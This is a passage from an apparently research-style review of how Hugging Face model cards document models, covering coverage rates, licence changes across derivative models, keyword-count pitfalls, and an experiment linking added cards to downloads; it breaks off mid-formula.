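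The unit of counting matters as much as the sample. Liang and colleagues report figures for accounts, models and downloads, all from the same day in 2022:

- 6,392 of the 20,455 accounts that had uploaded a model had written a card for at least one, or 31%
- 42.8% of models had a card
- models with a card received 90.5% of all downloads

From these figures, the average model with a card had almost 13 times as many downloads as the average model without one:

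(90.5 ÷ 32,111) ÷ (9.5 ÷ 42,859) ≈ 12.7

This means that a programmer who downloads a popular model will almost certainly find some kind of card, even though a large share of uploaders write none. It doesn't show that cards attract downloads, since well-known developers tend to write cards and also have many users. Testing that would need an experiment.

Many of the models without cards probably have few users or none. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2,942,466 model records in 2026, and only 97,940 of the models (3.3%) had more than 100 downloads. Some repositories may not even contain a model. Wu and colleagues noticed that repositories without model files were often small, so they excluded everything under 300 MiB (about 315 MB). This removed half of the 1.9 million repositories that were at least six months old,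 though it must have removed many real small models too. When they also required at least two likes, only 66,909 repositories were left.

A missing model card does little harm when the model is a student's exercise or an abandoned test. But none of these counts separates abandoned models from ones that people use without documentation. In 2022, models without cards still accounted for 9.5% of downloads.

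Schölzel's figure of just under 90% falls between the extremes because the threshold of three likes is low, but most models don't reach it. Schölzel selected models by their likes in November 2023 and then looked back over their history, so the sample leaves out models that never became popular. It also leaves out every repository from one user, TheBloke, who had uploaded a very large number of compressed language models. A few accounts like this can affect a count of repositories, since each can add hundreds of models with similar cards.

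Differences in what counts as a card have a smaller effect. Oreamuno and colleagues excluded empty cards, but Liang and colleagues do not mention doing so, which may explain part of the three-point gap between their results. Bajcsy and Keyrouz's figure is 67.3%. It would have been 68.4% if they had divided the number of README.md files by the number of models, because about 24,000 repositories have more than one of these files.

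*Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face to Foster Multidisciplinary AI Research* (Suryani, Karmakar and colleagues, 2025) uses the loosest definition of "model card", applying the term to every model's entry on the site, so every model has one. When an uploader supplies no information, the entry's tags contain only a default region, such as "region:us".

A model without a card may still be documented. Oreamuno and colleagues point out that some developers document their models elsewhere, such as on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also warn that their results may not hold for later models, because Hugging Face had grown to 350,000 models by the time they published.

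### More cards, and more models without one

The share of models with a card rose by more than half between the 2022 and 2025 studies, but the site grew so fast that the number of models without one rose too.

| | October 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 74,970 | About 1,860,000 | 25-fold |
| With a card | 32,111 | 1,247,149 | 39-fold |
| Without a card | 42,859 | About 613,000 | 14-fold |

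The share of models with a card did rise. If it had stayed at 42.8%, more than a million models would have lacked a card in 2025. Nearly all of the improvement came from new models, since even if every undocumented model from 2022 had later gained a card, those cards would make up less than 4% of the 1.2 million added between the two studies.

The same figures help explain why the share then stopped rising. Between the two studies, the site gained about 1,785,000 models and 1,215,000 cards, or 68 cards for every 100 models. Between the 2025 study and December 2025, it gained about 445,000 models and 305,000 cards, again 68 for every 100. When a steady share of new models have cards and new models greatly outnumber old ones, the overall share settles close to the share among new models. These are net figures, because people also delete models and add cards to existing ones, but they suggest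 that the overall share will stay at around two thirds unless uploaders or their software start adding cards at a different rate.

As Hugging Face grows, the number of undocumented models rises even if their share stays constant. It rose by about 141,000 between the 2025 study and December. Erfan and colleagues counted 1,145,805 repositories in their data created in 2025, compared with 100,576 in 2022. At the 2025 pace, with cards for 68 of every 100 models, the site would gain more than 350,000 models without a card in a year.

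Cards have probably become longer as well. The average card had 191 words in 2022, according to Liang and colleagues. For 2025, Laufer and colleagues report an average of about 436 words and a median of about 238. The median is the better guide because the average is raised by a few enormous files, the longest of which has about 2.8 million words. Even the 2025 median is higher than the 2022 average, so the typical card must have grown, though some of the extra words may come from templates.

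Models with more downloads tend to have longer cards. In Wu and colleagues' filtered sample, the median card length was 451 words for the top 10% of models by downloads and 234 words for the bottom 80%.

### What happens when someone fine-tunes a model and uploads it again

Much of the site's growth comes from derivative models. Laufer and colleagues built family trees of models by using the `base_model` field in each card's header to link derivatives to the models they came from. The tree for one version of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the original model and 146 derivatives. Eighteen of the derivatives, five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies, come directly from the original. Only two of those fine-tunes have derivatives of their own, but the tree reaches five generations. Some other lineages on the site reach almost 40 generations.

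Almost every model in a family tree has a card, partly because of how the trees are built. The `base_model` field is part of the card, so an uploader who provides no card normally can't use it to declare a parent. Some of the 613,000 models without cards may also be derivatives, but the trees normally leave them out.

Even among these, a derivative's card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, which is roughly twice as long. That works out to about 10,000 characters for the parent and 5,000 for the derivative. The derivative's card is still longer than the Hugging Face average of about 3,600 characters. The parent-derivative comparison is made pair by pair, so a famous base model with a long card and a thousand derivatives is counted a thousand times.

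As cards get shorter, software generates more of them. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these phrases in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merged or compressed models, which suggests that popular fine-tuning libraries are adding them. The true share of machine-written cards may be higher, because a script can write cards for hundreds of compressed models without including either phrase.

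Software can record details such as the name of the base model and the settings of the training run, but not why someone fine-tuned the model, who should use it or what it does badly. Hugging Face's template has the placeholder "More Information Needed" for sections like these. When Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in all 1.58 million README.md files, leaving out common words such as "the", the two most frequent were "information" and "needed". "Optional" and "section" were also near the top. Bajcsy and Keyrouz don't connect the ranking to the template, but unfilled templates are the most likely explanation.

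Templates would also help explain why two models derived from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which Laufer and colleagues found in both the models' metadata and the text of their cards. If each uploader changed the parent's description at random, the reverse would be true. Uploaders working separately tend to make the same changes, as they would if they were using the same tools.

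Other uploaders start from the base model's card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an attempt to collect good original cards from the top 1,000 models on the site. The researchers excluded derivative models because their cards often extend the base model's card. After they also removed non-English cards, 176 models were left.

An extended card may be more useful than a blank template because it at least describes the original model. But its test results are for that model and, like Inkling's safety score, may not hold for a retrained copy.

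### How licences change along a lineage

The licence also sometimes changes between a parent model and its derivative. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs and found different licences in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

The researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the licence changes. In that order, 84% of changes ran from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if the changes had been random. Most of the licences near the start are restrictive, such as Google's for Gemma and Meta's for several versions of Llama. Those near the end include Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons licences that allow commercial use.

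Google's licence for Gemma, as Laufer and colleagues quote it, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's terms. A company that reads only the derivative's card may conclude that it can use the model for anything, even though Google's conditions may still apply.

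The 14.98% figure does not measure violations, because some changes make the terms stricter, and a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets people release modified versions under other terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that uploaders' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Uploaders could also produce the same pattern by choosing a familiar licence without checking the parent model's.

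The form may be part of the problem, because each model has only one licence value, which can't express two sets of terms. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models (smaller models that it trained to imitate a larger one) are subject both to the MIT licence and to the terms of the base models they started from.

Language fields also narrow, with base models often listing many languages and their derivatives listing one or a few, usually including English. A derivative may still work in Swahili, but someone searching the site for Swahili models wouldn't find it if its card omits the language.

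The family trees contain only the links that uploaders or their software declare, and they treat different sizes of the same model as unrelated. They also miss a looser kind of descent, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. Chae and colleagues report that developers rarely disclose this in any standard way, so users can't tell whether a model's behaviour, such as which requests it refuses, came from another model. Hugging Face has also changed its fields and automatic text over the years, which may explain some apparent changes in uploaders' behaviour.

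### Counting machine-readable fields

Researchers can also count the structured fields that software can read, without analysing the prose. A company can use these fields to check the licences of 500 models without opening each model's page.

Suryani and colleagues collected these fields in two rounds, from February to April 2024 and from September 2024 to March 2025. Hugging Face grew from about 500,000 models to more than 1.4 million over that time. In both rounds, at most about a third of models stated a licence, and very few named a dataset. Almost half had no downloads, but the site switched from showing total downloads to showing only the past month's, so a model shown with none may have been downloaded earlier.

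Licences are much more common among models that people use. Erfan and colleagues found one for 73.14% of models with more than 100 downloads, and Chae and colleagues found one for 85% of the 500 most downloaded. The two studies' dates and methods differ, but the pattern is the same as for cards. Among models with at least three likes, Schölzel found that about 30% named their training data in the header in 2023, down from 40% in 2021 and 2022, even though the share of those models with a card had barely changed.

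The most detailed count of fields uses AI bills of materials. A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that a company can check whether any of them has a security flaw. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of a model's components and origins, including its datasets, licence and base model. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, using a free tool from the software security organisation OWASP. The tool collects the information it finds in a model's repository and scores the result out of 100.

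The score has five parts. For each part, the tool multiplies the share of possible fields that are present by the points available. The table gives the average share and the resulting points.

| Part | Points available | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields, such as a serial number | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
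| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and files | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.0 |

The tool deducts 5% when five or more important fields are missing, which would bring the total to about 54.2. The actual average was 54.31, so nearly all of the models must have received that deduction.

The scale makes this result look better than it is, although Erfan and colleagues describe it as moderately complete. The tool fills in required fields such as the serial number, so every model gets those 20 points whatever its uploader did. A model with the worst result in every part would score 46.6, which is also the lowest score in the data. The average model scored less than eight points above that, and no model scored more than 68.7.

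The results for individual fields are easier to interpret:

| Field | Models with it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 24,884 | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13,228 | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| A description that is more than a placeholder | 211 | 0.22% |
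| Energy consumption | 19 | 0.02% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0% |

The last row can't be an accurate description of the cards, because about half of the random sample of 378 cards that Oreamuno and colleagues read in 2022 had a section on intended use. The tool also found no ethical considerations, test metrics or training information for any of the 97,940 models. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. A zero may mean only that the tool missed the information because of how uploaders wrote it. The figure for descriptions could be too low for the same reason. The figures for licences and datasets are more reliable, because uploaders enter both in the header in a standard form.

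Model card fields often appear together. Of the 18,667 models with no licence, dataset or paper, only 2.87% documented technical limitations, compared with 37.02% of the models that had all three. Yet the share was highest, at 83.62%, among the 2,216 models that named a dataset and a paper but had no licence. The study doesn't explain this. Many of these models may have nearly identical cards, in which case the habits of a few card writers would account for the result.

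Derivative models score surprisingly well on this measure. The 269 models with the top score of 68.7 include many compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Their uploaders may have written very little themselves, since header fields and links are easy to copy from the original. A copy could therefore score well without explaining how compression had affected it.

### Cards that are empty or wrong

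All these methods establish that a file or field exists, but they provide very little evidence about whether its contents are informative and none about whether they are true.

The shortest card that Laufer and colleagues counted has 11 characters. At the other extreme, Bajcsy and Keyrouz found 14 README.md files that contained a model's numerical weights, evidently uploaded under the wrong name. Those 14 files took up 56.5 gigabytes, more than 11 times as much as the other 1.58 million combined. Bajcsy and Keyrouz removed them before analysing the text, but a simple count of README.md files would include all 14 as documented models.

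Headings can mislead in the same way. In the sample that Oreamuno and colleagues read, 31% of cards had a heading for intended use with nothing under it. Software that searches for headings would count those sections as present.

A model's popularity is a good predictor of whether it has a card, but not of how much the card says about safety and governance. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety and governance terms in the card. Counting terms is only a rough measure of depth, since a card can mention bias without reporting a test for it.

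To find out whether a card is accurate, researchers have to test the model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* did this for 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text, for example as positive or negative. The work required nearly 80,000 human annotations and a good deal of model training and evaluation. The paper reports that about 88% of the models' authors had overstated performance in their cards.

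## Reading the cards: what they say and what they omit

Researchers who analyse the text of model cards agree that developers usually describe how they trained a model, less often give its limits or test results, and hardly ever report its environmental impact. Estimates of the share of cards that contain risk information range from under a fifth to three quarters. They vary mainly because some researchers count any mention of a risk, while others look for a whole section or read the cards themselves.

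A model card can leave readers uninformed by omitting a section on bias, or mislead them by reporting an inflated accuracy score. Most of the research concerns omissions, because researchers can find them without running the model.

### Which sections developers fill in

Liang and colleagues measured how often each standard section appeared in the 32,111 cards they collected in October 2022:

| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
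|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Across all cards, the shares with sections on intended uses and on getting started fall between those for training and limitations. Cards for popular models include every section more often, especially citations, since many of these models come from research groups with a paper to cite. Even so, most of the 100 most-downloaded models had no limitations section.

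Training may come first because training software already has the settings and can write them into the card. Those settings were the most common topic in the training sections, appearing in 39.5% of them. Only 32.7% of training sections, or about a quarter of all cards, described the training data. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 87.3% of training sections described it.

Evaluation sections were often thin too. Liang and colleagues found results such as accuracy scores in 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true share must be higher, because they removed tables before analysing the text, and many developers put their scores in tables. The results they found tended to cover a whole test set and were not broken down by group, as Mitchell and colleagues had asked.

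The limitations sections of popular models often include disclaimers, such as a statement that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections contained disclaimers, compared with 11.6% across all cards. Only about half of the popular models' sections described a weakness in the data or the model.

Most of the environmental sections came from software. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 542 contained text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model and write part of its card. Only 97 cards, or 0.3% of those studied, had an environmental section from any other source.

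Oreamuno and colleagues read 378 cards from the same year and found that developers covered ethical considerations least often. Test metrics, citation details and caveats were also scarce. Bhat and colleagues had earlier read 50 cards and also found ethics covered least often, but the other gaps they found were in contact details, licences and performance charts. Rankings from two small samples can easily differ in the middle.

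### Datasets, bias and licences

For *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (2024), Pepe, Nardone and colleagues collected the records of 159,132 models in February 2023. Only 14% had a tag naming their training data, and 32% had one naming their licence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites another count, in which 37.8% of models had a machine-readable licence.

Software couldn't reliably detect a discussion of bias, so Pepe and colleagues read 389 cards from the most-downloaded models for each type of task. Of these cards, 72 (18%) described a possible bias. This figure applies to relatively popular models, whereas the figures for datasets and licences cover every model in the study.

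In the sample, 226 cards (58%) gave some information about training data, but 83 of those had no dataset tag, so counting tags alone would have missed them. Seventy-two cards mentioned data without linking to it, so a reader could not examine it. The card for one version of GPT-2, for example, names WebText, a 40-gigabyte collection that is not public.

Reinforcement learning models, which learn by trial and error, usually in a simulated environment, lowered both percentages. The sample included 62 of them, and none of their cards named a dataset or described a bias. Half of these models had 560 downloads or fewer. Without them, the share of cards with dataset information rises to 69% and the share that describe a bias rises to 22%.

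Developers wrote about some biases much more than others. Gender bias appeared in 32 cards and racial bias in 17. Only one card mentioned foreign accents or speech disorders, although the sample included 32 audio models.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. They found a licence for 85% of the models, "safety-specific fields" for 75.2%, and a reference to an acceptable use policy for 21.2%.

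They also searched for words connected with twelve risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists for generative AI. The three most frequent categories were:

- information security, in 288 cards (58%)
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in 256 cards (51%)
- harmful bias, in 183 cards (37%)

The word list is too broad for the second figure to show that half of the most popular models come with information about weapons risks. The weapons category includes any word beginning with "capabilit", and the security category includes "capabilities" and "availability", so a developer who praises a model's "multilingual capabilities" adds to both counts. Instructions for setting up a programming environment count towards environmental impact, and the word "synthetic", as in synthetic data, counts towards obscene or abusive content.

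The 75.2% figure may have the same weakness. Chae and colleagues don't define a "safety-specific field" precisely, and they say they analyzed the cards by searching for safety keywords. If the figure comes from that search, it is an upper limit on the share of cards that discuss safety.

Their finding about developers also holds without the word list. They used software to convert each card's text into numbers, so that cards with similar wording appear close together on a chart. Cards from the same large developer formed clusters, while those from smaller developers were scattered. Chae and colleagues conclude that a company's habits shape its documentation far more than a model's popularity does.

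Some of this clustering probably comes from copying. Qwen models made up 96 of the 500, and a company that releases a model in several sizes has little reason to write a new card for each. Near-identical cards would still support the conclusion about company habits, but they reflect fewer independent decisions than there are models.

### Warnings too general to test

Chae and colleagues found that developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they tested it, what went wrong, or under what conditions. A reader can't check such a warning or use it to decide which safeguards to add.

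Pepe and colleagues quote two passages that show the difference. One is from the card for Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, and the other is from the card for a version of the small language model DistilBERT that classifies text as positive or negative.

| | Stable Diffusion 2 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Image models "can also reinforce or exacerbate social biases" | The country named in a sentence can change the result |
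| Method | None | Put different countries into "This film was filmed in COUNTRY" |
| Result | None | Probability of a positive label: 0.89 for France, 0.08 for Afghanistan |
| Words on the bias list of Chae and colleagues | "exacerbate", "biases" | None |

Anyone can repeat the DistilBERT test in a few minutes. A company that wants to use the model on film reviews learns that it may misjudge reviews that mention Afghanistan. The warning about Stable Diffusion 2 would apply to almost any image generator, yet a keyword search would count that passage as a disclosure of bias and miss the one about DistilBERT.

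Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, measured how often a keyword search goes wrong. They collected 2,347 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub and searched them for words connected with ethics. They then read a sample of the matches:

| Source | Documents | Matches | Matches not about ethics, in the sample read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face model cards | 1,869 | 656 | 36.2% |
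| GitHub model card files | 173 | 149 | 5.6% |
| GitHub README files that mention a model card | 305 | 172 | 61.3% |

In the search for cards that discussed ethics, the words "disclaimer" and "private" caused many of the false matches on Hugging Face. "Disclaimer" often appeared in a note saying that Hugging Face's staff, not the model's developer, had written the card, and "private" could refer to an unreleased dataset. The search matched 35% of the cards, but after correction for false matches, only about 22% discussed ethics.

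Gao and colleagues removed both words and read 265 of the remaining documents closely. Because many uploaders had copied the same ethics text, they kept only one document from each group of near-identical texts. Developers wrote mostly about how a model might behave badly, and less about problems in the data or ways to reduce a risk. They usually described risks only briefly, and their advice was rarely concrete enough to act on, so even a correct match may lead to a sentence of little use.

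As a remedy, Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" with separate entries for direct harmful requests, requests disguised as role-play, and conversations that become harmful step by step. One sample entry is "Refuses 95% of direct requests". Developers would also report the test's size and date, and whether people or another model judged the answers. The template has eight main sections, although they acknowledge that long mandatory disclosures can crowd out more useful information.

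### Silence about other models' influence

Many developers train a new model partly on the output of an older one, and Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in a standard form. The older model can influence the new one in several ways:

- It writes some of the training examples, known as synthetic data.
- The new model learns to reproduce its answers, which is called distillation.
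- It scores the new model's answers during training, and the developer uses the scores to steer the new model.

The `base_model` field may not show any of this, because a developer could train a model from scratch on millions of ChatGPT answers and correctly leave the field blank.

Distillation matters for safety because the new model may inherit the older one's refusals, biases and errors. If a developer distils a model that refuses questions about explosives, the new model may refuse them too, but its developer may never have tested how easily a user can get around the refusal. Someone comparing two models might also treat their agreement as independent evidence even though both learned from the same source.

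Developers don't always know about all the synthetic data in their training sets, because web pages can contain text from other models, as some pages in the training data behind DeepSeek-R1 did. The template that Chae and colleagues propose lets developers answer "unknown" when asked about synthetic data, which is more informative than leaving the subject out.

### Use policies that conflict with licences

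The cards of 106 models refer to an acceptable use policy. For 89 of them, including Meta's Llama models, the policy is part of a custom licence. The other 17 are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy on prohibited uses.

By contrast, 61.4% of the 500 models have a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, and most of these have no use policy. Alibaba has published a use policy for Qwen, but the cards and licences of its 96 models don't mention it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count these models as having one. Counting them would have raised the share with a policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. A user who reads only a Qwen model's card sees a licence that permits nearly anything and may not learn that Alibaba forbids some uses.

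Alibaba would probably struggle to enforce its policy against that user. Chae and colleagues consider Apache 2.0 incompatible with a use policy because it grants broad rights without limiting how people use the work, lists every condition for passing it on, and does not require users to formally accept the terms. They add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had adequate notice of them.

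The standard definition of open source rules out restrictions on fields of use, so a developer who wants to forbid certain uses in the licence needs a custom one like Llama's. Open-source licences also rest on copyright, and no court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. Even when a licence is violated, the developer may never find out if the violator is running a downloaded copy.

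*Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use* (Nardone, Canfora and Di Penta, 2026), a later and larger study, found a similar concentration. Only a limited share of models had terms forbidding illegal or unethical use, and those models belonged to a few families.

### Comparing cards with ethics guidelines

Most of these studies measure cards against Hugging Face's template or a list of risks. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, started instead from what experts think developers should document. They drew up 43 requirements, mainly from 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics, and looked for them in ten cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

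All ten cards had information about the quality of the data, training or results. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones assessed the risks of using the model. None explained how the developer protected the model from outside threats or protected the privacy of people in the training data. With only ten cards, half of them chosen from good examples, these results can't show how often Hugging Face cards cover these topics, but they suggest that even well-regarded cards leave out a lot.

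Puhlfürß and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the original format, which included ethical considerations as a vague heading near the end. The format also omits some requirements entirely, so a developer could complete every section of a model card and still fall short of the guidelines. For example, several guidelines call for an explanation of how developers will keep a model accurate over time, but the 2018 proposal does not.

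### Why the figures disagree

After reviewing leading developers, *AI Transparency Atlas* examines 100 model cards on Hugging Face and rates each of eleven topics as detailed, only mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, though often superficially. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its answers.

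These figures for risk are much higher than those in most other studies:

| Study | Cards examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | All 32,111, October 2022 | A limitations section | 17.4% |
| Pepe and colleagues | 389, mostly popular, February 2023 | A description of bias, found by reading | 18% |
| Schölzel | Models with at least three likes, September 2023 | A heading with a word such as "risk", "bias" or "safety" | 15–20% |
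| Gao and colleagues | 1,869 popular models, December 2023 | Ethics keywords, corrected for false matches | About 22% |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Any word on the bias list | 37% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 of varied types, 2025 | Any coverage of bias, however brief | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | "Safety-specific fields" | 75.2% |

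The first four results are close together, and all of them count only a recognisable section or a passage that a person would accept as relevant. The three higher results are based on a much looser definition. They are also more recent, so some of the difference may be real improvement, but the change in definition is large enough to hide any trend.

The results also depend on which cards are sampled. More than 90% of the *Atlas* cards included test metrics, whereas Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in 15.4% of theirs. Removing tables lowered the second figure, but the *Atlas* sample probably also has fewer abandoned and barely documented models.

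A search for a short list of headings will miss sections with unusual names, so Schölzel's figure may be too low, whereas the unfiltered keyword counts are too high. The 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* had 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model and eight for the licence.

The *Atlas* also rates xAI much higher than the Foundation Model Transparency Index does. The *Atlas* used three language models to score public information about 50 AI models, and xAI's models received about 80% of the available points. The index gave xAI 14 out of 100. One reason for the gap is that the *Atlas* assigns 45% of its points to critical risks and safety tests, while the index includes many more questions about data, computing and the company's business. The index also scored an older model, Grok 3.

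Even on the more generous scale, developers omitted a lot about safety. A model could earn up to four points each for information about deception, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and child safety, or 200 points per topic across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

### Are the omissions shrinking?

The two studies that followed cards over time found opposite trends in how often cards discuss limitations or risks. Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a limitations section fell by about 0.28 percentage points a week up to October 2022. Evaluation sections also became less common, while the share of cards with a training section rose by 0.23 points a week. Schölzel found that the share of cards with a heading about risk rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over the three years to September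 2023.

Both results can be right, because Schölzel included only models with at least three likes, while Liang and colleagues included every model with a card. Developers of popular models may have been adding risk sections while many more uploaders published short, partly automatic cards. Schölzel also noticed that developers seldom expand a card after finishing it. If so, most progress has to come from new models, because the gaps in old cards remain.

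Emissions remain among the least documented topics. Schölzel found keywords related to them in 2–3% of model cards, while Liang and colleagues found an environmental section in 2.0%. That share was growing by about one percentage point a year, but mostly because of the two automatic tools.

More recent studies don't show a clear improvement in the documentation of limitations or bias. Nardone and colleagues followed models for more than a year and found that information about datasets, bias and licences was still limited. In 2026, Erfan and colleagues found documented technical limitations for about 17% of models with more than 100 downloads, almost the same share that Liang and colleagues had found for all cards in 2022. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a large improvement among popular models should have produced a higher figure.

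### When a card is inaccurate

Researchers have checked the accuracy of cards much less often than their completeness. The overstated scores that *Model Hubs and Beyond* found came only from models that classify sentiment, and the developers weren't necessarily dishonest. A developer who tested a model only on film reviews may have reported its score correctly, even if the model does worse on other kinds of text.

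Users report similar problems with larger models. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. Some users had trouble reproducing the benchmark results that developers reported, though they may have gotten lower scores because they worded the questions differently or ran a compressed copy of the model. Only 12 threads concerned benchmarks, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. By comparison, 72 threads were about documentation and example code, and four were about bias or content moderation.

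A licence label can also be misleading. Some models from Mistral and from Moonshot AI's Kimi family use a "Modified MIT License". According to RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026), the modifications make it neither the MIT licence nor open source. Uploaders usually select "other" in the licence field, which is accurate but gives a company's software almost no information. RedMonk could not rule out that some had chosen a standard licence by mistake.

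Some licensing mistakes occur after the card is written, when people build software with the model. Pepe and colleagues compared models' licences with those of 17,365 GitHub projects that used them, and found 707 cases of a permissively licensed project relying on a restrictively licensed model. For example, a Salesforce research project under the permissive BSD licence used an Italian image-and-text model under GPL-3.0, which requires people to release modified versions on the same terms. These are possible violations, since courts may disagree about whether loading a model creates a derived work.

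Claims about training data are the hardest to check. Researchers can at least look for errors in the description of a public dataset, but they have to take the developer's word about a private one, such as WebText. Even when a dataset is public, its release doesn't prove that the developer trained on all of it and nothing else.

### Is the documented model the one in use?

A card may be complete and accurate but describe a different model from the one people are using. For an open-weight model, a user can compare the downloaded file with the one on the developer's page by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. A matching checksum confirms that the files are the same, but it doesn't prove that the developer ran the tests on that version. For example, outsiders can't verify Z.ai's assurance that it tested the released version of GLM-5.

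Customers of a hosted model usually can't make even the first check, because the model runs on a company's server and they don't have access to the weights. The company could replace the model with a compressed copy to save money, or change its instructions and filters, while keeping the same name. A customer who runs the same test questions every week might notice a difference, but it could also be due to chance, because language models often give different answers to the same question.

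The problem grows as a product changes. *AI Transparency Atlas* reports that developers rarely update their documentation after changes to a model's training, abilities or safeguards, and that many don't number versions consistently. A customer who finds a safety score from January may be using a version from June with the same name. Unless the card and the service both identify the exact version, the customer can't tell whether the score still applies.

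## Experiments and user studies: what makes developers document more

Developers who write sparse model cards mostly blame a lack of time, and the people who use their models mostly ask for technical help. Neither gives developers much reason to write about risks. Researchers have measured what cards leave out far more often than they have tested ways to get developers to add it. The evidence on causes comes from one experiment on downloads, one small lab study, a survey, and trials in which language models wrote the cards.

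### Adding cards to 42 models

If a better card brings a model more users, developers have a selfish reason to write one. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether it does. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 models. All were among the site's 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and previously had no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

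The team compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after its new card appeared. As a control group, they picked 92 models at random using the same criteria and left their pages alone. They measured each model against its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models wouldn't dominate the result, and then calculated:

effect = (change in models given a card) − (change in control models)

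Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affected all the models equally, such as the growth of the site.

| Week of upload | Models given a card | Change in their downloads | Change in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (95% confidence interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The first batch shows no effect and the second shows a large one. Averaged across all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12%, almost entirely because of the 16 in the second batch. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch, because fewer people were downloading models. The holiday can't easily explain why the two batches differ, because it fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models were measured over the same holiday.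 With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that became popular for unrelated reasons could account for much of the rise.

This is still better evidence of cause than any comparison of existing cards, because the researchers, rather than the models' owners, chose which models got a card. At most, it suggests that a detailed card may raise the downloads of a model that is already fairly popular. Liang and colleagues describe adding cards only as "moderately correlated" with downloads.

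The experiment can't show which part of a card helped. A card with a code example and a limitations section might attract users only because of the code. The experiment also measured only how users responded to cards, not whether developers write more of them once they learn that cards bring downloads.

### Why studies disagree about popularity

Other researchers have compared existing cards, and most find that popular models have better ones. Liang and colleagues found that cards averaged 521 words for the 100 most-downloaded models, 384 for the top 1,000 and 191 for all models with a card. Jones and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, graded cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the 1,000 least-downloaded.

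*Model Hubs and Beyond* reports a fairly strong link between documentation and downloads among 500 models that classify sentiment. Four annotators checked every model card for 39 items in Hugging Face's template. The share of items that a card fully covered had a correlation of 0.62 with the model's download rank, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Yet Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety and governance terms among the site's 500 most-downloaded models. Both results can be right, partly because the two samples cover very different ranges of popularity. Chae and colleagues studied only models near the top of a site that has more than two million. The sentiment models range from famous to nearly unused. The top 100 of the 1,207 that the researchers identified account for more than 99.99% of downloads.

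A standard formula shows how much a narrow range can weaken a correlation. If the correlation over the full range is *r*, and popularity in the sample varies only a fraction *u* as much as it does overall, the expected correlation in the sample is:

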